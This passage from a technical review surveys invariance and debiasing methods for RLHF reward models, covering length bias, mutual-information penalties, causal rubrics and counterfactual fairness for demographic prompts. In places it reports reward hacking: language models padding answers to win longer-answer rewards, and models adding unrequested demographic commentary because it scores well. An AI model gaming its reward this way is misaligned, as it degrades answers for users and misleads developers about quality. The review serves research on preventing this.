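The theorem on constant risk doesn't apply to these reward models. Length is a property of the answer being scored, so it is not exogenous, and hidden confounders such as the writer's effort may affect it. The penalties also act on the prediction instead of the residual, so if people really do value longer answers, that preference remains in the residual.

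The distribution shift also differs from the one the theorem assumes. Training a language model changes how many of its answers are long, which the theorem would allow, but it also changes what the answers contain. The model can produce answers unlike any in the preference data, and the direction of the shift depends on the reward model itself, so no set of test distributions fixed in advance covers it.

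The guarantee for anchor regression also fails, because length is not exogenous and reward models are not linear. The collection period or a randomly assigned rater would be a more plausible anchor than length. A penalty on such a variable might protect against changes in raters, but it would not specifically stop a language model from padding its answers.

Researchers can make length exogenous by randomly choosing which answers to lengthen or shorten while preserving their content. Any effect on the reward then comes from the rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses controlled rewrites of this kind to learn how a reward model's internal representation changes with length, then adjusts the model's final layer. The method depends on the rewrites changing nothing else that matters, which is hard to guarantee when shortening a detailed explanation.

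### Newer methods and the problem of naming the flaw

Some later methods still target a named attribute but compare answers within pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) minimises the mutual information, another measure of dependence, between the predicted preference and the difference in the attribute within each pair. Prompt-specific constants cancel within a pair, so they no longer cause a problem. But if better answers are usually longer, making the predicted preference fully independent of the difference in length still removes useful information.

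The direction of length bias can also vary. On mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) finds that ordinary reward models give longer answers lower rewards, so a fixed penalty on length would have made their bias worse. The paper's model separates features that predict the reward from irrelevant ones, and gives average rewards that hardly vary with length.

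Every penalty on a named attribute requires developers to know what to measure. They can count words easily, but measuring flattery or misplaced confidence requires a classifier or human labels, and errors in either weaken the penalty. *BiasReducer* handles several predefined attributes and decides which to correct for each data set, but it can't correct one that nobody has listed.

The information bottleneck, which Ahuja and colleagues added to IRM, can be used without naming the attributes to ignore. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses this approach and also looks for unusual internal representations as a sign of reward hacking. But a general limit on information doesn't specifically target length or flattery, so the network may keep either one if it predicts preferences well. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses another language model to identify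 the qualities that should matter in an answer, so its success depends on how well that model identifies them.

### Penalties elsewhere in language-model training

Developers can also apply invariance methods to the language model directly. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, train a small model on a larger model's worked solutions. They rewrite each problem in four fields (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure. Instead of adding a penalty, they shrink the parts of each training update on which the four versions disagree. These are the accuracies on unfamiliar problems from one reasoning benchmark:

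| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Four-field data, ordinary updates | 75.1% |
| Four-field data, reduced updates | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the data. The modified updates add 4.3 points and roughly double the training time compared with a standard efficient method. The data's environments are closely matched, which is rare in natural data.

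*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. The paper shows that a reward model can score the same answer differently depending on which prompt in a pair it accompanies. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the language model more helpful but also increases the differences between the two groups.

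The best method tested takes the answers written for one group, swaps the demographic words, and scores them under the other group's prompt. It then penalises the squared difference between the average reward of these swapped answers and that of the answers originally written for that prompt. Scoring both sets under the same prompt cancels any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt. This method gives the best results on open-ended answers, but it and the three alternatives tested only slow the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, and none keeps the language model as even-handed as it was before.

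One alternative is to average an answer's rewards under the two prompts. This reduces stereotypes, but the language model starts adding paragraphs of unrequested comments about demographics. Demir and colleagues suspect that averaging doesn't discourage these comments because they score well under both prompts.

Invariance is also the wrong goal for some prompts, such as medical questions where the patient's sex affects the correct advice. The researchers therefore label each pair by whether the answers should match and apply the penalty only to pairs whose answers should. They acknowledge that these labels involve contestable value judgements.
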